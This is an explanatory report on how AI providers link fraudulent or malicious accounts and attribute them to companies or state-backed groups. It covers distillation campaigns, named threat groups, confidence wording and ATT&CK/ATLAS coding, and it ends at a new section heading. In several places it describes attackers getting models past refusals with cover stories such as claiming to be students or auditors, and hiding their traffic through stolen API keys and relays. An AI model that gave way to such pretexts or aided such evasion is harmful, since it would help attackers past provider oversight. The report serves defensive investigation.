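Account resellers break the assumption that traces are independent. A reseller may register all its accounts with the same email service, pay with cards from the same issuer and send all traffic through the same relay. Suppose each of these three traces has a ratio of 50 on its own. Multiplied together, they give 125,000, and combined with a rare template that has a ratio of 10,000, they turn starting odds of 1 to 1,000,000 into 1,250 to 1. But if the three traces always occur together, they show only that both accounts came from the same reseller. They should then count once, with a ratio of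 50, which makes the correct odds 1 to 2.

The template and the target list in the earlier example could also have come from the same source. If the downloaded template included a sample list of targets, two strangers who both left it in place would seem to be interested in the same targets. Investigators can rarely identify such a source from conversations alone, so they have to search public code collections and the forums where people trade prompts.

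### False merges and false splits

A false merge puts two operators' accounts in one cluster, and a false split leaves one operator's accounts in several clusters. Ordinary events can lead to either mistake.

| Trace | How strangers come to share it | How one operator's accounts come to differ |
|---|---|---|
| Address or payment details | They use the same relay or reseller | The operator buys from several |
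| Working hours | They live in the same time zone | The team works in shifts or automates its prompts |
| Prompt template | They downloaded it | Different programs need different prompts |
| Targets | The targets are in the news | Each member of the team has separate targets |
| Code | They started from the same public project | The operator has unrelated projects |

Stolen credentials can cause a false merge that unfairly links victims to their attackers. Criminals whom Anthropic suspects of belonging to the extortion collective ShinyHunters stole AI keys from their victims and used one for about three weeks to attack other organizations. An investigator who relied on account records would have put the attackers in the same cluster as the key's owner.

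Linking accounts in a chain can also group unrelated ones. If account A resembles B and B resembles C, investigators may group all three even when A and C have nothing in common. A set of 20,000 accounts contains almost 200 million pairs. If all the accounts are unrelated and a test wrongly links one pair in a million, it will produce about 200 false links, any of which can merge two clusters. Investigators can limit these errors by requiring a new account to resemble most of a cluster instead of just one member.

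When members of one operation do different jobs, their accounts can be mistaken for those of separate operators. In the suspected North Korean job scheme that OpenAI disrupted in 2025, one set of users, probably the core operators, automated résumé writing and looked for recruits. A second set, probably their contractors, filled in job applications. The second set also used ChatGPT to write what looked like messages to the core operators about their pay and the false identities they were using, which linked the two sets.

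In another 2025 case, accounts that used infrastructure related to two known Chinese hacking groups came from the same networks but did different work. Some researched targets and adjusted scripts, while others administered servers and wrote software. This pattern is about equally consistent with one organization with two departments and two organizations with a common supplier. OpenAI described the subsets separately and disabled all the accounts, so its response didn't depend on which explanation was correct. The distinction would matter more to anyone trying to name the group responsible.

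How much certainty investigators need depends on what they plan to do. Odds of 1 to 2 that an account belongs to the operator easily justify reading its history, but are a poor reason to ban it. A high threshold for bans protects unrelated users but leaves more of the operator's accounts running.

### The distillation networks

The largest published examples of linked accounts involve distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. Developers routinely distill their own models into smaller ones, but Anthropic's terms forbid competitors to distill Claude, and the company doesn't sell access to Claude in China.

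In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Many of the prompts looked harmless individually. One type of prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning, as any business might. But variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, and all targeted the same narrow skill.

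Anthropic used different evidence to link the accounts to each company. DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronized traffic in identical patterns and shared payment methods, as though one system were distributing the work among them. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of various types, which made it harder to recognize them as one campaign, but metadata in the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot employees. With MiniMax, Anthropic compared the timing of the traffic with the company's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Legitimate customers also try new models on the first day, so the switch alone would be weak evidence. Anthropic also says that in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

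In September, Anthropic reported further campaigns, bringing its total since February to seven Chinese companies. It gave exchange counts for five of them.

| Company | Published | Period | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | Not given | Over 150,000 | Part of the 24,000 |
| Moonshot | February | Not given | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds |
| MiniMax | February | Not given | Over 13 million | Part of the 24,000 |
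| Alibaba | September | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot | September | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day period |
| DeepSeek | September | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million | Not given |
| Zhipu | September | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day period |
| Xiaomi | September | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |

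The other two companies were SenseTime, which had bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax, which Anthropic says resold access through a shell company.

The widely reported figure of 151 million exchanges comes from Anthropic's own text and covers Alibaba alone. It averages about 1.6 million exchanges a day, which is consistent with the reported peak of nearly 3 million. Eastland's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of 'illicitly' accessing Claude AI model* reports that in June Anthropic told US senators and White House officials that operators linked to Alibaba had conducted 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts. That earlier count ran from 22 April to 5 June, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. The two periods overlap, so adding the figures could count some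 exchanges twice.

The numbers of accounts are harder to reconcile. In September, Anthropic described two main pools of Alibaba accounts. It said the first had nearly 5,000 accounts, but didn't give the size of the second or explain how either pool related to the 25,000 accounts in its letter. Investigators may have used different criteria to decide which accounts belonged to the cluster.

Alibaba's program inserted one fixed prompt into each request, which made Claude write out its reasoning between text markers before answering. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reported that Anthropic used this shared prompt to attribute the activity to a single coordinated effort. If Alibaba wrote the prompt itself and never published it, the prompt is very strong evidence, for the same reason as the private template in the hypothetical example. The accounts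 were weaker evidence, because some of them also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which used the same relay services as Alibaba. In February Anthropic had described one such service with more than 20,000 accounts, which mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. Requests sent through the same account in such a network may therefore come from different operators.

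The content of the conversations could also mislead investigators. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude. One of those customers was working with data from an agency of Russia's defense ministry, and another was analyzing surveillance footage for what Anthropic thinks was probably the Chinese military. An investigator who looked only at the prompts would have seen many unrelated users, some of them alarming, and missed the company forwarding their requests.

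Moonshot's accounts also show why a provider needs to link accounts. Together, 5,380 accounts sent almost 300,000 requests over ten days, but each averaged fewer than six a day, which is less than an ordinary customer sends. Alibaba's accounts were much busier, with up to about 850 exchanges a day each at the peak, and a simple usage limit might have caught many of them.

When Anthropic banned the first pool of accounts in Alibaba's campaign, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. The accounts were cheap, with disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards, and the company could evidently afford to lose thousands of them. Reducing the volume of requests is harder for a company that wants millions of examples of Claude's reasoning. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organization before acting, instead of banning them one by one.

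All these attributions rest on evidence that Anthropic has described but mostly not published. The joint advisory from the US agencies supports them only in part. The agencies named six companies, including five of the seven that Anthropic named, and reported MiniMax's move to a new model within 24 hours. Anthropic had published that detail in February, so the advisory may partly repeat the company's own findings, and treating the two as independent could count the same evidence twice.

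The accused companies have said little. Alibaba had no comment on the June letter when Bloomberg asked, and Moonshot declined to comment on the agencies' advisory, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*. China's commerce ministry responded to the advisory by calling the accusations groundless, describing distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatening countermeasures, as Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* for the state-run Global Times. In June, the same newspaper quoted a similar defense from Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, in Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026). Their argument is a fair reply to objections to distillation itself, but it doesn't address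 who opened the accounts.

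## Attributing linked accounts to state-backed groups

Attribution is a judgment, with a stated confidence, about who runs a cluster of accounts. It takes far more evidence than linking the accounts does. Investigators can ban a cluster without it, but knowing the operator helps them warn likely next targets and recognize the same people elsewhere. A government that wants to respond politically also has to name somebody.

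In *Navigating the Trade-Offs of Cyber Attribution*, Collier and Ronis (2023) describe three stages of attribution at Mandiant, a Google-owned security firm. Analysts first group related traces into a cluster, then profile the operator's skills, behavior and motives, and finally try to identify the people or the sponsor. The later stages depend on the first, so if analysts mistakenly merge two operators, the profile will mix their traits and won't accurately describe either one.

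For accounts on an AI model, the work comes down to four questions.

| Question | Typical evidence | What the answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Do these accounts have one operator? | Shared code, prompt templates, targets or payment details | Who the operator is |
| Which country does the operator work from? | Prompt language, working hours, places the users mention | Whether the operator works for that country's government |
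| Who is the sponsor? | Internal documents, a named employer, the outlet that publishes the results | Which unit or team did the work |
| Do other investigators already track this group? | Servers, malware or methods from earlier intrusions | Whether those investigators defined the group correctly |

Investigators can answer these questions in a different order. If an account connects from a server that a known group uses, they can start with the last question and take the country and sponsor from earlier work on that group.

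### From a country to a sponsor

Language and working hours are usually the first clues to a user's country. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes "Peer Review", a set of accounts that OpenAI concluded likely originated in China. The users wrote prompts in Chinese during mainland business hours, at a pace that suggested people typing rather than a program. Neither language nor working hours are conclusive, since mainland China shares its time zone with Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia, where many people also write Chinese. The subject matter helped narrow down the origin, because the users had ChatGPT translate announcements of Uyghur rights protests in Western cities and write comments about Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans.

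Identifying a sponsor is much harder, as the same accounts show. Their users were promoting a tool for monitoring social media, and had ChatGPT proofread claims that the tool's findings had gone to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents watching protests abroad. Those claims would connect the work to the state if true, but OpenAI couldn't verify them, and they appeared in what looked like sales material, whose writers had reason to exaggerate. One user also wrote a performance review that claimed credit for phishing emails on behalf of unnamed clients in China.

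Users sometimes reveal their state ties themselves. In September 2026, Anthropic published a case involving three Iranian accounts, grouped as GTG-34001. The users hid their location with VPNs and foreign phone numbers because Claude isn't available in Iran, but in conversation they repeatedly named their locations, employers and jobs. Some of the documents they produced had the branding of the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization, a state body, in the footer. Users can lie about their employers, but Anthropic also found public sources that confirmed the roles of people involved. The users also had good reason to be truthful, because Claude couldn't draft a usable plan for a ministry without knowing which ministry it was for.

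Investigators match accounts to a named group by comparing them with what others have seen of that group. After a tip from an industry partner, OpenAI banned several accounts potentially associated with North Korean hackers. Some used methods consistent with those of a group called Velvet Chollima or Kimsuky. Others were potentially related to an actor that "a credible source" had linked to a second group, Stardust Chollima. The match to Stardust Chollima depends on two uncertain links, from the accounts to the actor and from the actor to the group, and OpenAI could check only the first against its own records.

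A partial match can be misleading. Some accounts that OpenAI banned wrote comments much like those of Spamouflage, a well-known Chinese influence operation. OpenAI says it might have linked them to Spamouflage if it had seen only the comments. But the accounts had also written long anti-American articles in Spanish, which Latin American news sites published, mostly under one person's name and sometimes with the name of a Chinese company.

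### Words for confidence

Google's *Suspected Attribution* defines a fixed confidence scale for customers: "Confirmed" means full confidence that activity belongs to a group, "Suspected" means moderate or high confidence, and "Possible Association" means low confidence. Analysts might choose "Suspected" when several good pieces of evidence overlap. A single overlap, or a similarity in methods that many attackers use, supports only "Possible Association". Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, gives each piece of evidence separate scores for its credibility and the reliability of its source.

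OpenAI and Anthropic mostly express their confidence in an attribution with phrases such as "likely", "potentially associated with" and "consistent with", without attaching numbers. Readers can easily take "consistent with" to mean more than it does. Evidence is consistent with a group's involvement if that group could have produced it, even if other groups could have produced it just as easily. Anthropic calls its attribution of GTG-20006 "consistent with public reporting" on the Russian group Midnight Blizzard, which is a weaker claim than saying that the two are the same.

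Collier and Ronis also separate confidence from specificity. Analysts may be very sure that a Russian state sponsor is behind an operation and much less sure which Russian group carried it out. The arithmetic makes this unavoidable:

P(this group and this state) = P(this state) × P(this group, given this state)

If investigators are 95% sure which state is behind the accounts and, assuming they are right about that, 60% sure which group is, they should be only 57% sure of both. A report that gives a single confidence level for both the state and the group may therefore mislead readers about one of them.

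Defenders need information while an attack is still under way, so Mandiant publishes findings before it is certain who is responsible, labeling the activity with a provisional UNC number (short for "uncategorized"). Soon after the SolarWinds compromise of 2020, in which intruders reached many organizations through one company's software, Mandiant released details about "UNC2452". It merged that cluster with the Russian group APT29 many months later.

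### Why one group has several names

Microsoft calls one Russian military intelligence group Forest Blizzard and used to call it STRONTIUM. Other researchers call it APT28 or Fancy Bear. Google also used the name FROZENLAKE until July 2026, when it renamed the group LAKE RELIC.

Some of this is branding, but the companies also have different evidence. One may see a group's phishing emails, another its malware on customers' computers and a third its conversations with a chatbot. Google's *Updated Cyber Threat Actor Naming System* (2026) warns that exact comparisons between companies' groups are rarely possible because each company defines its groups by the activity it can see. Google had two naming systems until July 2026 because Mandiant and Google's own Threat Analysis Group had tracked attackers separately.

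Names can also lose most of their meaning, as Collier and Ronis say happened to "Winnti" because different organizations applied it to so many doubtful clusters.

In June 2025 CrowdStrike (2025), another security company, announced that it and Microsoft were matching up their names for the same actors. Microsoft called the result a reference guide and said the companies weren't trying to create a single standard. The guide makes reports easier to compare, but "overlaps with", Microsoft's usual phrase, doesn't mean "is identical to", so an AI developer may find that accounts matching one company's version of a group fall outside another's.

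Many of the newer names also indicate which country analysts have concluded is behind the group. The second word of Google's names is CASTLE for China, ION for Iran, NEPTUNE for North Korea and RELIC for Russia, while Microsoft uses Typhoon, Sandstorm, Sleet and Blizzard, respectively. These names are easier to remember than numbers, but readers who see the country each time may forget that the attribution is a judgment.

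### The February 2024 disclosure

Microsoft and OpenAI made the first public attributions of this kind on 14 February 2024, when they named five state-affiliated groups that had used OpenAI's models. Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) gave most of the details, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) confirmed that the company had terminated the accounts it identified.

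| Group, in Microsoft's naming | State link, according to Microsoft | Some other names | What it used the models for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest Blizzard | Russian military intelligence, GRU Unit 26165 | APT28, Fancy Bear | Research on satellite communications and radar imaging; basic scripts for handling files and data |
| Emerald Sleet | North Korea | Kimsuky, Velvet Chollima | Finding think tanks and experts on North Korea; drafting likely phishing messages; studying published software flaws |
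| Crimson Sandstorm | Probably Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps | Tortoiseshell, Imperial Kitten | Phishing emails, including one meant to lure prominent feminists to a fake website; web and app code; ways to avoid detection |
| Charcoal Typhoon | Chinese state-affiliated | Aquatic Panda, RedHotel | Research on companies and security tools; scripts; translation; commands of a kind used after a break-in |
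| Salmon Typhoon | Chinese state-affiliated | APT4, Maverick Panda | Questions about intelligence agencies and notable people; translating technical papers; fixing code; ways to hide a running program |

Microsoft made the match by starting with groups it already tracked. Its threat-intelligence team was following more than 300 threat actors at the time, including 160 state actors, and knew some of the servers and other infrastructure they used. The team collected activity from that infrastructure and passed it to OpenAI, which looked for misuse on its own platform. With ScopeCreep, by contrast, OpenAI started with the accounts and never named a group.

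Investigators can attribute accounts by starting from infrastructure even when the conversations reveal little. Microsoft compared Salmon Typhoon's questions to searches for public information, and no classifier could have recognized a Chinese espionage group from them. In other cases, the conversations gave the attribution some extra support. Emerald Sleet was known for sending deceptive emails to experts on North Korea, and its users asked ChatGPT to find such experts.

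This method finds only groups that someone already tracks, and only when they connect through known infrastructure. It also depends on the earlier attribution being correct. If Microsoft had linked a server to the wrong group, OpenAI would still have banned the right accounts but attributed them to the wrong group. Neither company published the addresses behind the match or the number of accounts. Because OpenAI relied on Microsoft's information, the two announcements are not independent evidence.

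The groups mostly used ChatGPT for the same tasks as office workers and programmers. Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft had seen a notably new kind of attack, and OpenAI said GPT-4 offered "only limited, incremental capabilities" for malicious cyber work. Microsoft sorted the groups' activities into nine categories, which other developers later adopted.

### A match through the attacker's own code

Google made one of its clearest links between accounts and a state-backed group because the attackers gave Gemini too much information. iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says* describes the case of MUDDYCOAST, an Iranian group also known as TEMP.Zagros. Its members got help with custom malware by telling Gemini that they were university students working on final projects or academic papers about cybersecurity.

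One request concerned a script that would receive encrypted commands from a remote server and run them. The users pasted in the script without removing the server's domain name or encryption keys. Google used these details to disrupt the group's wider campaign.

The domain and the secret encryption key are much more useful for attribution than a cover story about being a student or the language of a prompt. An investigator can search for the domain in records of earlier intrusions. The key is even stronger evidence, because two unrelated programmers won't generate the same one by chance, although one could copy it from the other's malware. Both helped Google with this campaign, but attackers can easily replace them, so they may be useless for recognizing the next one.

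### GTG-10007 and the question of state direction

Anthropic identified some of the people in GTG-10007, the Chinese-speaking group whose agents searched security appliances for flaws, but did not identify a sponsor. The operators probably lived in Changsha, in Hunan province. Two were undergraduates studying computing and communication engineering at a university in the province. One of them had interned at Sangfor, a Chinese security company, and was interviewing for an offensive cyber role at another, QiAnXin.

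CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* says at one point that two undergraduates ran the whole program for finding flaws. Anthropic itself says only that there were several operators, two of whom were students.

The group targeted about fifty organizations in fields from retail to healthcare, including government agencies in several countries. It took hundreds of megabytes of students' personal data from an education-technology company and got into a retailer's live systems. It also retrieved citizens' names, phone numbers and addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency. In one month, one automated workflow found more than a dozen possible zero-days, which are flaws that the product's maker doesn't yet know about.

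The group's activity suggests that it had a state customer. It scouted government networks in the Middle East, Europe and Southeast Asia. Thirteen agents ran on a schedule to collect public material, including military doctrine, regional defense news and contract notices from US military websites. Another program scored and summarized the results in the style of intelligence reports, then sent them to a distribution portal. The portal suggests that the group expected someone to read the reports, which is less likely if its members were students practicing for a job.

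Other facts fit state backing less well. The targets included more than a dozen Chinese companies, and Anthropic says the operators' hands-on work targeted only victims in China. That is hard to reconcile with the records from the Southeast Asian agency, unless the agents took those without a person directing each step. A foreign-intelligence service would not normally need to break into Chinese retailers. A group that wanted practice, data to sell or a portfolio of exploits to show employers might do so, and might also collect military documents in the hope of selling them.

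Anthropic calls the operation espionage and says that the collection matched state intelligence priorities, but it doesn't claim that any agency ordered or paid for the work. The internship and the interview don't show this either. Security companies hire people who can find flaws, and applying to one doesn't show who assigned the applicant's current targets. The evidence for the country is strong, and the evidence for the operators' identities is fairly strong. State direction remains plausible, but to establish it investigators would need evidence such as a payment, a list of assignments or an official recipient for the reports.

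### Sophistication as a clue

Anthropic wrote in its September 2026 report that sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation". Ten years ago, an investigator who found an operation using previously unknown flaws and custom malware against dozens of targets at once would probably have suspected a government rather than a couple of students. Anthropic reasons that such operations used to take a lot of labor, and states could afford teams to scout networks, write tools and sort stolen data. AI models now do much of that work for anybody.

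Anthropic's best example is GTG-50029, a single French-speaking hacker who attacked European political parties, media and think tanks for a political cause in spring 2026. With Claude's help, the hacker exploited an undocumented flaw in WordPress, a popular program for running websites, and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. The hacker also built a search engine over tens of millions of stolen records so that anyone could look up people affiliated with the targeted movement.

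The method from the previous section shows how much AI could weaken sophistication as evidence of state backing. Suppose that 60% of state groups run sophisticated operations but only 2% of other threat actors do. Sophistication then has a likelihood ratio of 30 in favor of a state. If AI raises the share among other actors to 30%, the ratio falls to 2. With starting odds of 1 to 20 that a new cluster belongs to a state, a sophisticated operation would raise the probability to 60% in the first case but only to about 9% in the second. These figures are hypothetical, but they show that sophistication can lose most of its value as evidence even if states don't change their behavior.

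Nobody has published figures on how common such capable amateurs are, and Anthropic's published cases can't show this because they were chosen for being unusual. The claim is most convincing for work that agents can do, like writing tools and scanning networks. Anthropic's cases provide less evidence about other marks of a well-funded operation, such as years of patience or a recruited insider.

Unsophisticated requests are not good evidence that an account lacks state backing. In 2024, Forest Blizzard, a group within one of Russia's military intelligence units, was asking for help with file handling and regular expressions, a standard way of searching text.

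Anthropic suggests that intent now separates states from other actors. Investigators have to infer intent, mostly from the choice of targets and the use of the stolen data, but people still control both. Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) also found that human operators kept control over objectives and targeting in most malicious uses of AI. The hacktivist published stolen data about one political movement's supporters, and the ShinyHunters criminals demanded money. A government could imitate either, though, and a thief might steal military documents because they sell well.

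### False fronts and hired operators

A false flag is evidence that an attacker plants to make somebody else look responsible. Language is among the easiest things to fake, since the model can translate and the attacker can write malware comments in any language. The attacker can also schedule automated prompts for another country's office hours.

An AI provider has an advantage in attribution because it can see a user's instructions as well as the finished product. In GTG-04001, a Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to write pro-Russian material for a local radio station. Most of it read like the work of a local journalist, but the operator also had Claude draft employment contracts, which listeners weren't meant to see, that required loyalty to "Russia and its contingent". Anthropic linked the operator to Politology, an influence organization that it believes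 Russia's foreign intelligence service has controlled since late 2023. The first tip came from outside researchers, who also independently confirmed who was involved.

An operator who expects the provider to read everything could plant false instructions too. Keeping this up for months would be harder, because the operator still has to get real work done, and each useful request reveals something about what they want. Evidence is therefore most likely to remain reliable despite a false flag if it comes from things the operation can't function without, such as control of its servers, the use of stolen data and the staff's routine paperwork. Evidence that appears only where an investigator would look for it deserves suspicion.

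When the operator is a hired contractor, investigators may identify the right company and still not know its client. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites, under the label GTG-54002, to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France. The sites took different political sides for different audiences. Their articles included 318 about the Democratic Republic of Congo, which typically supported its government, especially against Rwanda. Anthropic couldn't confirm who had commissioned the work and found no evidence that any government directed it. The articles' slant might suggest a Congolese customer, but it isn't enough to identify the client, since a business with mining interests or a politician's supporters might want the same articles. Contracts, invoices and the client's own instructions would be much better evidence, if the contractor ever puts them into a conversation.

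One contractor may also work for several sponsors. OpenAI found a ChatGPT account that wrote articles for websites belonging to two Iranian influence operations, STORM-2035 and the International Union of Virtual Media, which researchers had treated as separate. The two might be one organization or might have hired the same writer. OpenAI suggested only that they may be related "at least on the operator level".

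### Shared tools and stolen keys

Tools have become a less reliable way to recognize a group because attackers increasingly download the same ones. Anthropic found two attackers with no known connection, the French-speaking hacktivist and the Russian-speaking criminal GTG-50020, using public frameworks like PentAGI, which supply ready-made scaffolding for attacks by AI agents.

Google Threat Intelligence Group saw a similar overlap among suspected Chinese actors. In late 2025, the group APT31 told Gemini that it was a security researcher trying out Hexstrike, a toolkit that lets a model run hacking programs. By May 2026, Google had also analyzed a suspected Chinese actor who used Hexstrike against a Japanese technology firm. Anyone can download the toolkit, so its use in both cases is little evidence that APT31 was responsible for the second.

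The material an operator adds to a public tool is more useful for attribution than the tool itself. Agents store target lists, stolen passwords and notes from earlier sessions, and GTG-10007 kept all of these between sessions, along with standing instructions. Finding one group's private notes in a new account is strong evidence of a connection, because unrelated operators who download the same framework won't independently write the same notes. However, the new account's operator may have stolen or bought them.

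Stolen API keys deprive investigators of a different kind of evidence, the attacker's own account records. The hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. A custom scanner searched public software containers for exposed keys and tested them. A local relay then rotated requests among the working keys, which mixed the attacks with the owners' normal traffic. The name, payment details and country on each account belonged to a victim.

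The content of the requests still came from the attacker. A retailer that uses its key to answer customers' questions has no ordinary reason to probe a political party's website. If several unrelated companies' keys are used to probe the same party with the same private tools, the simplest explanation is a single attacker. Investigators can then look at language, targets and methods instead of billing records. In this case, those were enough for Anthropic to describe a single French-speaking actor with a political motive, but it did not publish a name or identify a sponsor.

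## Classifying how attackers use language models

Security companies often disagree about which group they are looking at, but they can still describe what the group did in common terms. For attacks on computer networks, they commonly use ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' methods. The American nonprofit MITRE maintains the catalog and describes it as a common language for defenders (MITRE, 2026).

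### What a shared catalog is for

ATT&CK sorts what attackers do into tactics, such as getting into a network or stealing passwords, and the techniques for achieving them. Many techniques have more specific sub-techniques. Each entry has a number. For example, T1587 is "Develop Capabilities", and T1587.001 is its sub-technique for developing malware.

MITRE ATT&CK's technique numbers make cases easier to compare. If one company writes that a user "disguised" some malware and another writes that a user "packed" it, readers can't tell whether the two users did the same thing. If both companies use T1027, the number for obfuscated files, anyone can count the cases together. The companies can also use the numbers to warn each other about a method without sharing a user's conversations.

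Defenders label their detection rules with the same ATT&CK technique numbers, as Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19* explains for users of its security software. A team that does this can list the techniques it has no rules for, but someone still has to write the rules that recognize those techniques in a log.

### Microsoft's nine categories

When Microsoft and OpenAI named five state-affiliated groups in February 2024, Microsoft also published nine "LLM-themed" categories of misuse, which it hoped to fit into MITRE's catalogs.

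| Category | What the attacker uses the model for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-informed reconnaissance | Learning about technologies and possible targets | Emerald Sleet looked for organizations concerned with North Korea's nuclear weapons |
| LLM-enhanced scripting techniques | Writing or improving scripts | Emerald Sleet wanted a script to pick out certain user events on a computer |
| LLM-aided development | Building programs, including malware | The ScopeCreep developer improved Windows malware step by step |
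| LLM-supported social engineering | Translating or writing messages that manipulate people | Crimson Sandstorm drafted an email that claimed to come from an international development agency |
| LLM-assisted vulnerability research | Finding or understanding flaws in software | Emerald Sleet asked about "Follina", a published flaw in a Windows support tool |
| LLM-optimized payload crafting | Refining the code that an attack delivers | Attackers ran AI agents alongside deliberately vulnerable test systems, apparently to make their payloads more reliable |
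| LLM-enhanced anomaly detection evasion | Making malicious activity blend in | Crimson Sandstorm asked how to disable antivirus software through Windows settings |
| LLM-directed security feature bypass | Getting around access controls | Criminals used a model to help find a way past the two-factor login of a server administration tool |
| LLM-advised resource development | Building or modifying tools and planning operations | The Chinese group APT27 used Gemini to speed up work on software that probably managed a network of relay devices |

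The groups in the 2024 disclosure illustrate only five of these categories. The examples of payload crafting, security bypass and resource development come from a May 2026 report by Google Threat Intelligence Group. That report didn't use Microsoft's scheme, so another analyst might classify the examples differently. Google doesn't believe that the criminals who got past the two-factor login used Gemini. It inferred that a model was involved from the style of their code, which included an invented severity score for the flaw.

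Microsoft itself used two labels that are not among the nine categories on the list. It labeled some of Charcoal Typhoon's requests "LLM-refined operational command techniques" and some of Salmon Typhoon's "LLM-aided technical translation and explanation". The Charcoal Typhoon requests got their label because they concerned the kind of commands an intruder uses after breaking in.

The categories also overlap. Crimson Sandstorm wanted code to delete the files in a folder after a program closed. Microsoft classified the request as evasion, but could equally have classified it as scripting. Two companies could see the same behavior and publish different counts unless they also agreed on rules for such cases.

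### The same conduct in ATT&CK and ATLAS

MITRE's companion catalog, ATLAS, covers attacks on AI systems and attacks that use them. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) lists 66 techniques and 33 case studies in the October 2025 release. That release also introduced a rating of the evidence for each technique. "Feasible" means that the technique has worked in research, "Demonstrated" that it has worked in an exercise or demonstration on a realistic system, and "Realized" that a threat actor has used it in a real incident. Cunningham (2026) reported that MITRE has also begun writing software that would let defenders rehearse ATLAS attacks in its simulator, Caldera.

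Google Threat Intelligence Group used both catalogs in its May 2026 report, which lists 13 techniques from ATT&CK and 12 from ATLAS. Attackers downloaded public software that combines many API keys behind one address, and Google coded this as obtaining tools in both ATT&CK (T1588.002) and ATLAS (AML.T0016.001). Google gave only an ATT&CK number to padding malware with useless code, and only an ATLAS number to posing as a security expert so that a model would answer requests it might otherwise refuse.

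Most of the ATT&CK entries describe the attack, while most of the ATLAS entries describe how the attacker obtained or used the model. In ATT&CK, phishing is T1566 whether a person or a model wrote the email. Google explains the model's role in a sentence beside the number, so a database that stored only the number would omit that role.

An invented case shows how the three schemes divide up the same behavior. In it, an attacker uses a script to register twenty accounts and claims to be a security auditor when talking to the model. The attacker asks who works in a shipping company's finance department, then has the model write an email to one of those people and a program that copies files. The model pads the program with useless code. After the program infects one computer, the attacker has the model generate commands to reach a second one through SSH, a standard way to log in remotely.

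| Step | Microsoft's categories | ATT&CK | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registers accounts with a script | None | T1588.007, Obtain Capabilities: Artificial Intelligence | AML.T0021, Establish Accounts |
| Claims to be an auditor | None | None | AML.T0054, LLM Jailbreak |
| Looks up finance staff | Reconnaissance | T1591.004, Identify Roles | None |
| Writes the email | Social engineering | T1566, Phishing | None |
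| Writes the file-copying program | Aided development | T1587.001, Malware | None |
| Pads it with useless code | Anomaly detection evasion | T1027.016, Junk Code Insertion | None |
| Reaches the second computer | None | T1021.004, Remote Services: SSH | AML.T0102, Generate Malicious Commands |

In the two MITRE columns, "None" means Google's tables have no matching entry, though the full catalogs may have one. No single scheme covers the whole case. ATT&CK comes closest, but without the ATLAS column readers would hardly know a model was involved.

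The table also leaves out how the steps were connected. The attacker could have typed each request by hand over two weeks, or given an agent one instruction and come back an hour later. The codes would be almost the same in both cases, even though an attacker using an agent could repeat the operation against a hundred companies.

### What 832 banned accounts were doing

Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts was a large test of how well ATT&CK fits the misuse of AI. The company's reviewers also used the study to decide which kinds of case deserve attention. Guru and colleagues selected the accounts from those the company banned between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts with enough detail to code, so the sample isn't random. They summarized each account's activity, extracted the methods described in the summary, and matched these to version 18 of ATT&CK.

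The result was 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques and sub-techniques and all 14 tactics in that version. The average of 16.7 observations per account is very close to the median of 16 techniques per account, so an observation is probably one technique recorded once for one account. If so, the figures measure how many accounts used a technique rather than how often they used it, and a user who wrote one piece of malware counts the same as a user who wrote fifty.

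| What the accounts used Claude for | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Any form of defense evasion | 84.4% |
| Developing malware (560 accounts) | 67.3% |
| Obfuscating files or information | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a computer | 55.9% |
| Disabling or weakening security tools | About 55% |
| Injecting code into a legitimate program | 30.3% |
| Lateral movement (54 accounts) | 6.5% |

On most accounts, attackers used Claude to prepare attacks or make malware harder to detect, and on comparatively few they used it to move around inside a network. Methods common in real intrusions, such as manipulating a victim's cloud services, were rarer than Guru and colleagues would have expected from ordinary attacks.

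Common techniques provide little evidence that two accounts share an operator. If 64.7% of malicious accounts obfuscate files, finding that a second malicious account also does so can multiply the odds of a shared operator by at most about 1.5 (1 divided by 0.647). Even lateral movement, which is rarer, could multiply them by only about 15. The prompt templates and private code discussed earlier can multiply them by thousands. Because an ATT&CK number identifies only a type of behavior that many attackers share, investigators who want to link accounts need the details that make one attacker's version unusual.

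### Did the attackers become more dangerous?

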